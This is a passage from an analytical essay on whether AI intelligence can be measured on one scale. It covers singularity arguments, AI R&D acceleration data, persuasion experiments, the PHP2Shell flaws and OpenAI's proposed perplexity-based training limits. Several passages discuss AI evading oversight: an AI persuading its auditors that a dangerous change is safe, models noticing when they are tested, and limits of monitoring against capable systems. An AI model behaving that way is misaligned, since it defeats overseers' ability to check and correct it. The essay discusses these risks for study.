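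This makes an explosion harder but doesn't rule it out, because each generation of machines may also do more research. Suppose the current machines can do 1,000 researcher-years of work in a year, and designing the next generation takes 1,000 researcher-years. The next generation arrives after 12 months. If it can do twice as much work, and its successor takes one and a half times as much work to design, that successor arrives 9 months later, and the one after it in less than 7. If this pattern continues, each interval is a quarter shorter than the last, and all of them together add up to four years. If the work needed triples each time while capacity still doubles, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty.

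Thorstad's other main objection concerns bottlenecks. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Somebody still has to mine materials, build chip factories and generate electricity. The calculation is right, but a tenfold speed-up in AI research would be enormous, and researchers might find a way round a bottleneck. Still, the objection shows that an explosion requires progress on nearly every part of the work.

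Thorstad also finds Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis very thin. Chalmers argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when all the easy ideas were still available. He also thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. If he is right about this, there is another reason to state the argument in terms of design ability, as Chalmers does in his second version.

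Another objection to the singularity depends on the scale used to measure performance. Thorstad cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in odds. Thorstad asked defenders of the singularity for a plausible measure that grows exponentially. They could produce one by changing the units, but that would prove very little.

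### How the scale changes the shape of the curve

Bostrom's model of an explosion, as Thorstad describes it, shows how much the units can do. In the model, the rate at which a system's intelligence I grows is the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to I, and difficulty falls as 1/I, then dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^2$$

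Suppose that I starts at 1. Dividing both sides by I² and integrating gives −1/I = t − 1, so

$$I = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

which is infinite at t = 1. With the numbers in Bostrom's book, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Now measure the same systems on a different scale, J = 1 − 1/I. Since 1/I is 1 − t, J is simply t.

| Time t | Intelligence as I | Intelligence as J |
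|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 |

J increases whenever I increases, so the two scales rank all systems in the same order. A chart of I shows explosive growth, while a chart of J shows a steady climb. If intelligence can only be ranked, neither chart is more accurate, and it makes no sense to ask whether progress in intelligence is speeding up.

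Some facts stay the same however intelligence is scaled, including the order of the systems and the date on which a machine first does a named task. For example, rescaling intelligence would not change the date OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, 8 September 2026. Quantities with their own units, such as the number of chips a factory makes in a month or the amount of research a laboratory finishes in a year, also keep their meaning.

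Part of the singularity also remains on either scale, because the process passes every system with a finite I before t = 1. Under ordinary exponential growth, dI/dt = I, passing them all would take forever. The claim that machines will pass every possible system by a certain date is therefore about order and dates, and doesn't depend on the choice between I and J. It is an extraordinary claim, because physics presumably limits which systems anyone can build.

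Proper units don't guarantee that a trend will last, though. Thorstad cites world population, which is measured in people and grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century. A famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### One set of models and two curves

AI progress can look steady or explosive depending on how it is measured. In the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) compares the two best-known measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen in roughly a straight line. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has risen exponentially. Both measures cover much the same models, and Lewis argues that they show essentially the same progress on different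 vertical axes.

According to Epoch AI, the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier types of model. Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Together, the two trends imply about four ECI points for each doubling of the time horizon. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

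The similarity comes partly from the formulas. METR estimates a model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time t as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where h is the model's time horizon and α sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The ECI uses the same curve, with a model's capability minus a benchmark's difficulty in place of the two logarithms. The logarithm of the time horizon therefore does the job that capability does in the ECI. When capability rises in a straight line, the time horizon rises exponentially.

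The choice between them greatly affects how large a single advance appears. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, that gain of 426 minutes was a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same gain was 5 points, from 150 to 155, while Opus 4.5 was 24 points ahead of the original GPT-4.

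Lewis finds the first description absurd, and most people would probably agree. But he doesn't think the second is right either, because the size of an ECI point also depends on an assumption. Under Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, raising a benchmark score from 88% to 95% takes more than three times as large a gain in capability as raising it from 50% to 57%. If the curve were a straight line with its ends cut off, the two gains would be equal. Lewis notes that both curves fit the data about equally well, and concedes that the choice between them has little effect on the overall trend. He worries more that researchers keep building new benchmarks to separate the latest models, which means the scale changes along with the models it measures.

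This could partly explain the speed-up in 2024. Models trained to reason step by step arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as earlier ones. METR's set of tasks has a similar change, from very short software actions to longer jobs, so its agreement with the ECI may not be independent confirmation. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the models may simply have improved faster.

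In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the shape of the trend by fitting eight curves to each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later results. One of the curves becomes infinite at a definite date. For the three measures that had sped up, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the others, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting the curves, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth in hours. The results help forecast each measure, but they can't show whether intelligence itself is heading for a singularity.

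A time horizon is at least measured in hours, which have a true zero, and models do now complete much longer METR tasks than before. Lewis objects to reading the hours as amounts of ability. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult who remembers the times table answers much faster than a child who has to work it out, and the same adult might need weeks with a textbook for a question that a mathematics PhD student answers in an afternoon. If he is right, steady improvement in a machine will always produce a time horizon that grows exponentially.

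The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error the size of the differences between individual people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor changes every horizon but not the doubling time. The people METR timed on the hardest tasks may have been more skilled than those it timed on the easy ones, which could change the doubling time, but outsiders lack the data to check.

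The hours also don't transfer well to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what models could handle in OpenAI's own work and 41 times what they could handle in Google's.

Lewis considers other measures, including how well models predict text, and finds that none of them has intervals we can trust. He thinks economic figures are the least bad option, because a dollar of revenue at least measures something people care about. He thinks we do know something beyond the order, since we can often tell that one gap is much larger than another. He also doesn't rule out a better scale one day. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently. Physicists eventually developed a theory of what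 temperature is, but nobody has such a theory for intelligence yet.

### Which versions survive

If intelligence isn't a quantity, nobody can say that it will grow exponentially or become infinite. Chalmers's three premises also fail as he first stated them, because they compare distances between minds.

A weaker version of the singularity argument still works if we can only rank machines by intelligence. In this version, each machine can design a better one, and the series eventually surpasses every person at every task on some list. It gives no date for this, and it requires the further assumption that the improvement doesn't level off before then, as it can when each gain is smaller than the last.

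A stronger version of the argument measures research and time instead of intelligence, as in the example with 1,000 researcher-years. In this version, each generation of machines will shorten the time until the next, because the research machines can do grows faster than the research needed to build the next generation. Rescaling intelligence doesn't affect this argument. Researcher-years are an imperfect unit, since a machine may do work that no number of people could do, but calendar time is a perfect one. People who reject a single scale of intelligence can still accept this version.

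The argument from speed also survives. In 1996, Yudkowsky imagined machines that take two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the machines now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The whole infinite series of doublings takes four years. Speed is measured on a ratio scale, so the arithmetic makes sense, although the laws of physics would stop the process at some point.

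We can measure how fast AI research is going without deciding how much each ability counts, even though machine design also takes many abilities. AI models are much better at writing code than at judging which research is worth doing, and the pace of research reflects the combined effect of both abilities. In the same way, the final score settles a football match without anyone deciding how much passing counts compared with tackling. If judgment holds research up, the next model will arrive later.

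### Evidence from automated AI research

How fast AI is speeding up its own development is therefore a better test of the argument than any intelligence score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence from inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

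The main figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. "Twice as fast" here means twice as many points a year, so the claim depends on a point in 2026 representing the same improvement as a point in 2024. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, as Lewis suspects, part of the speed-up is a result of how the index measures progress.

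METR also reports that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning that connects the scores to AI's share of the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the findings to mean that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. This conclusion extrapolates far beyond a short and uncertain trend.

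Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to research effort, and more effort produces better models. In his view, the report shows that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. It is also evidence against the view of economists who expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra labour, since research sped up even though the supply of computing power didn't grow any faster. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and some better algorithms may work only in larger training runs, which extra labour can't replace. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but is far from certain.

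His loop doesn't depend on the ECI's intervals, although he uses the ECI to describe it. The loop's strength is the extra labour that each extra unit of labour produces. If the top of the scale were stretched, each point would supply less labour, but each unit of effort would produce more points, and the two changes would cancel.

A laboratory could measure that strength more directly by giving similar research teams the same computing power but different amounts of AI labour, then comparing how long they take to reach a fixed result. The result could be training a model that matches a chosen older one with half the computing power, which can be judged without a scale of intelligence. If doubling the AI labour nearly halved the time, computing power would not yet be a serious bottleneck. Repeating the test with a new target for each generation of AI would show whether the problems were getting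 harder faster than the machines were getting better at solving them.

Another useful measurement is how much people still contribute. Klainerman notes that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has improved algorithms that help to train its own language model, but that people still direct the work. He compares this to attempts to create life from simple chemicals, where chemists can produce many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. He also doubts that a system that optimises for a goal can invent an entirely new framework, and asks what goal would have led one to discover calculus. Companies could test whether AI can sustain its own progress by recording how long research continues to advance when nobody intervenes. His doubt about new frameworks will be harder to test until AI research needs one.

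Finally, Chalmers's H requires that gains in AI research spread to other abilities. Developers could test this by picking tasks that they don't train for and that no computer can mark, such as planning a hospital's budget or settling a dispute, and having people judge each new generation's attempts without knowing which model produced them. If the results improved as AI research sped up, an explosion in machine design would probably reach much of the rest of life. If they didn't, machines could keep getting better at building machines while remaining poor at such work.

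## What the choice of view changes about risk

Many people who doubt that intelligence is one quantity also doubt that superintelligence is the thing to fear, though machines that were excellent at some work and poor at the rest could still do a great deal of harm. Oldenburg and colleagues think the two doubts are linked. On their account, realists, who see intelligence as a single capacity, regard superintelligence as the main risk and look for general principles that would make any AI system safe. Pluralists, who see many separate capacities, worry about separate threats, such as biased software in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation, and want a separate answer to each. Oldenburg and colleagues add that the groups overlap, since some researchers worry about both superintelligence and present-day harms.

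As a description of two camps this seems roughly right, but neither conclusion follows from its premise.

In this account, realists reason that if intelligence is one process and models keep getting better at it, machines will surpass people and develop coherent goals that they pursue in every domain. But the existence of a single scale doesn't determine how far machines will advance along it. Thorstad accepts that general intelligence exists and still doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. How well a system achieves goals also doesn't determine which goals it has, or whether it pursues any when nobody has given it a task. And even if intelligence is a single quantity, its risks may not have a single solution, just as a fever and a warehouse fire both involve high temperatures but need different responses.

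The pluralists' conclusion has prominent counterexamples. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that intelligence is a single quantity, yet they fear superintelligence more than almost anyone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the single scale, in Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and they worry about several separate risks. But they recommend one overall approach to the catastrophic ones, which is resilience, meaning policies that help society adapt when things go wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends this approach to slower and more diffuse harms. The same policies can help with separate risks, just as a seat belt helps whether the driver skids on ice or falls asleep.

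Someone who thinks intelligence can be measured on a single scale will watch a model's overall score for signs of risk, while someone who doesn't will watch particular abilities. Two cases from 2026 show why this difference matters.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change the minds of 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI arguing for that position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much more each group of human persuaders moved opinion than the control conversation did, and how much more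 the AI systems moved it than each human group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers (third experiment) | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI stayed about four points ahead.

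In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

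So the AI's lead was mostly a matter of quantity, though no one would call that quantity general intelligence. On this one task, the lead resembles Vinge's "weak superhumanity", where the advantage is speed.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games in March. Anyone who judged the model by those games would have expected it to do much worse than a professional fundraiser.

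The effects were limited. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants had also signed up for a paid study, and most people don't give a stranger fifteen minutes of their attention. But if a campaign could get millions of voters to talk to an AI in the week before an election, the effect would only need to last until they voted.

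### Flaws in software

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on almost any server using PHP. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers at Google's security company Wiz said they found the flaws independently some weeks later, using models from OpenAI and Google.

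*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024 but couldn't find a way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. Two years later, Calif's team used AI tools to produce working attacks. This makes it hard to judge danger from a scale of ability, because harm needn't rise in step with ability. A burglar who can set four of the five pins in a lock gets no further than one who can set none, but needs only a small improvement to get in.

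The ability to attack PHP also came from security experts and models working together. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious, and Constantin quotes its view that no model can unearth "all bugs" with simple prompts, "At least for now". The firm had used only generally available models, without special tools, and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Ranking the model against an expert would not have measured what they could do together, and criminals can form such teams too.

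Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attackers first tried to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes. European and British security agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attacks succeeded but large-scale ones were hard to find. Whittaker concluded that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the small amount of damage, because a disaster that people prevent looks much like a false alarm.

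Pluralists could point out that this threat had a specific fix, which was to install the patch. But the same ability to find flaws also works on the software of banks, hospitals and power stations. Experts in each field can fix the flaws found there, but someone still has to keep track of the ability itself, because it threatens all these fields at once.

Someone also has to consider how abilities combine. Suppose an attacker must talk an employee into revealing a password and then exploit a flaw inside the company's network. If each step works one time in ten, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If AI makes each step three times as likely to work, the attack succeeds 9% of the time. An expert on fraud and an expert on software would each correctly report that the danger in their field had tripled, but a successful attack on the company would be nine times as likely.

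### Waiting for a humanlike machine

Schneider's warning about waiting for a humanlike machine applies to both cases. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that people might also overlook a dangerous system because the stranger an intelligence is to us, the easier it is to miss what it is doing. A person baffled by a simple game would rarely be a brilliant political campaigner, so we are used to taking one failure as a sign of others.

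A missing ability offers some protection when a dangerous plan requires it. A system that forgets everything overnight would have trouble running a fraud that takes months, unless it kept good notes or had human accomplices. But such protection can disappear quickly, as progress on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed.

Oldenburg and colleagues raise a difficulty for pluralists. If machines think so differently from people that human measures don't apply to them, it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether they are becoming dangerous. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest an answer. The researchers measured what happened to the people an AI talked to, so they didn't need to know whether it argues the way a debater does. The harm people worry about would also happen to people, who could count it in votes, pounds or hacked servers, however differently the machine thinks.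 But such counts give little warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole debate about intelligence is a distraction and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. By the standards of people without technology, modern humans are already "superintelligent". Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

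Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing. The fear is that greater abilities will give AI systems more power, and that humans will then lose control of them. Many researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power away from a sufficiently capable system, so they work on alignment, which means making sure even a powerful system acts in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent systems from gaining that power. They propose giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

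In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Deutsch's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. When he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel later thought that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Physicists don't run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

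The Stalin example is less damaging to Legg and Hutter's definition, which sounds almost the same. Their measure is based on how well an agent would do across a great many environments, and in most of them Stalin would have no army. In a chemistry laboratory, he would have been an ordinary beginner. But Patel is right that an AI could be excellent at science and have no power, and that training models to write code doesn't obviously make them good at acquiring power.

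The obvious reply is that some abilities are ways of getting power. Persuasion is one of the main ways people win authority and trust. A system that plans well could also gain access to money and computers through a series of requests that each look reasonable. The comparison with chimpanzees is also about power, since chimps now depend on people's decisions. One of Patel's readers added that an AI can copy itself and share memories with its copies, so a single system could provide much of the cooperation that a politician has to win from other people.

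Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI would be much easier if superhuman persuasion turned out to be an unfounded concern. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They had already noted that tests with charity donations don't settle this, because people often give to charity willingly. So the 2026 experiments don't refute the prediction, but they do weaken the reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that human persuaders were already close to the limit of what is possible, and that speed makes little difference to most real-world tasks. In these experiments, the AI beat champion debaters, and its lead disappeared when the researchers limited its speed and the length of its replies.

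The restriction to self-interest also leaves out a case that matters for control. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI might influence the judgment of the people who audit it. If the AI convinces an auditor that a dangerous change is safe, the auditor can approve it without knowingly sacrificing anything.

AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, argues that there is no reason to expect persuasion to reach its limit at the human level. It reasons that someone who had known only one village could hardly have predicted a speaker as persuasive as Ronald Reagan, and that the best speaker so far may likewise not be the best possible. The experiments give this limited support. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. But the AI won by supplying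 more claims, and the experiments don't show how much further that method can go before people stop reading.

AI systems may also gain power without cunning, because people hand it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They point out that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people. AI Futures answers that the pace depends on the least cautious users. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, and thinks most of this use bypassed their institutions. If AI spreads this way, limits on a hospital's official software won't restrict what its doctors ask a chatbot. The chatbot would have a form of power if thousands of doctors usually followed its advice.

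### What "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argues that AI lacks the most basic features of a human mind, including consciousness and the capacity to feel pain, joy or love. At a 2023 conference, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks the term implies that people are nothing more than problem-solvers and encourages them to value their own agency less.

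Vallor agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to build powerful but unreliable systems into critical infrastructure and weapons, and says only that the argument doesn't need the word "superhuman". That seems right, because a description such as "better than champion debaters at changing opinions in a text chat" is more informative, and people can check it.

But the features that Vallor says AI lacks limit its influence less than one might expect. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the human canvassers. If Vallor is right that it felt nothing, appearing to care is enough to get people's money. AI's lack of real moral feeling is then no reassurance, because conscience sometimes holds back a gifted human persuader.

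Vallor also regards talk of superhuman AI as an ideology that can make people embrace AI or fear it. A company that sells AI benefits if customers believe its product will soon surpass them, but a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if politicians believe AI is a tool like any other. Since both beliefs serve somebody's interests, we can't tell which is true by asking who benefits. Hackenburg and colleagues ask the more concrete question of who will control persuasive AI. Even if every campaign had access to the best models, their developers could still tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

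AI can pose risks without an intelligence explosion, as the persuasion results and the PHP flaws show. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking the world, and people could still lose their livelihoods. But faster progress would make most of these problems worse. The PHP maintainers issued their fixes about two months after Calif found the first flaw, and defenders might not have that long if models gained important new abilities every few weeks.

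So the picture of a machine climbing past Einstein on a line can be misleading even if the danger is real. Many Victorian reformers believed that bad smells caused cholera. They were wrong, but they were right that filth was deadly, and their theory helped to get sewers built. It also led London's authorities to flush cesspools into the Thames, which supplied much of the city's drinking water. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to accept the theory along with the warning and wait for machines to pass "human level", while particular abilities cause harm before that happens or even if it never does.

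### What would remain in dispute

Much of the argument about risk would continue even if everyone agreed to describe each AI system by the same set of separate abilities, with reliable human scores for comparison. AI Futures writes about whether intelligence can be ranked at all, "We're not sure how much of a crux this is".

The motives of AI systems would still be uncertain, because test scores show what a system can do when it tries, but not what it will try to do when nobody is checking. Two researchers who agreed about every score could disagree about whether training gives systems lasting goals of their own. Evidence for such goals has to come from the systems' behavior and inner workings.

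People would also disagree about how long control can work. AI Futures accepts that monitoring and restricted access are useful while systems are near the human level, but compares relying on them beyond that point to using ordinary computer security against a foreign intelligence service. Ordinary security assumes that you know which of your tools and colleagues you can trust, while a spy agency has to worry that its own staff are working for the enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to become such an opponent. Partly for this reason, they think society has decades to adapt, while AI Futures expects self-improving AI within two to ten years. Better measurement would narrow the disagreement about dates, but the restrictions can't be tested against much more capable systems until those systems exist.

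People also disagree about how to act on a risk that nobody can calculate. As AI Futures quotes them, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers took more measurements. They reject policies based on the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past events to estimate it from. AI Futures replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. A quarter of them put the chance before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. It adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the new coronavirus because the worst forecasts rested on unproven assumptions. AI Futures is right that not knowing a probability is no reason to treat it as zero, but how much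 to give up to reduce the risk is a separate question. The answer could differ greatly between a minor precaution and one that delays new medicines by years.

Finally, people would disagree about what counts as harm. Vallor would object to a world in which people left their important decisions to machines, even if the machines decided well. Others would call that progress. Two people could accept all the results of the donation experiment and still disagree about whether a charity that raised three times as much money this way had done anything wrong.

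## Limits on AI development set by a single number

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree not to develop their models beyond a certain point until they can monitor them better, and define that point largely by one number. Anthropic replied twelve days later that the number is a poor guide to what a model can do. Both companies say they want shared limits, so they disagree mostly about measurement.

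### How developers compute loss

The number is pretraining loss. Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving science problems or writing programs, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that this second stage also teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Pretraining loss measures only the model produced by the first stage.

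Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in the test. Suppose two models assign the following probabilities.

| Next word | First model's probability | Negative log | Second model's probability | Negative log |
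|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.00 | | 1.54 |

Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. It is 7.4 for the first model and 4.6 for the second. For each word, the uncertainty in the first model's prediction is about the same as in a choice among 7.4 equally likely words. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. Loss is also called "log-perplexity".

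OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. Code is much more predictable than ordinary prose, so OpenAI's recent models have losses below 1 on this sample.

### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes a language model as a compressor and argues that other techniques mostly use the intelligence that compression produces. If he is right, developers can watch for new abilities by tracking loss.

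*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed newer model. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a summary on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with each level.

| Loss | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
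| 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to one long-open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last range, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of checking models to work less well by then, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be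 a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

People filled in the table's right-hand column only after the models existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The case for stopping near 0.70 is therefore that earlier drops in loss came with large, unforeseen changes and another drop may bring more. It doesn't assume that a particular danger begins at 0.70.

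The size of a drop is also hard to interpret. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would shrink a compressed copy of the test code by about 16%, and it would make the correct text of a 100-token passage about three million times more probable. Both figures are accurate, but neither measures how much more intelligent the later model is.

Loss also has a floor, and nobody knows its value. Some of any text is arbitrary, such as a programmer's choice of variable name, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only about a sixth. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges this problem and warns that tiny drops close to the floor could bring very large gains in intelligence.

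Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published an essay on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the two want companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They suggest perplexity as the measure. But OpenAI's curve includes only models, so it doesn't show where a person would fall. It can show that one model predicts code better than another, but working out how far a model exceeds human ability would take some other measurement.

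### Two measures that sped up at different times

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

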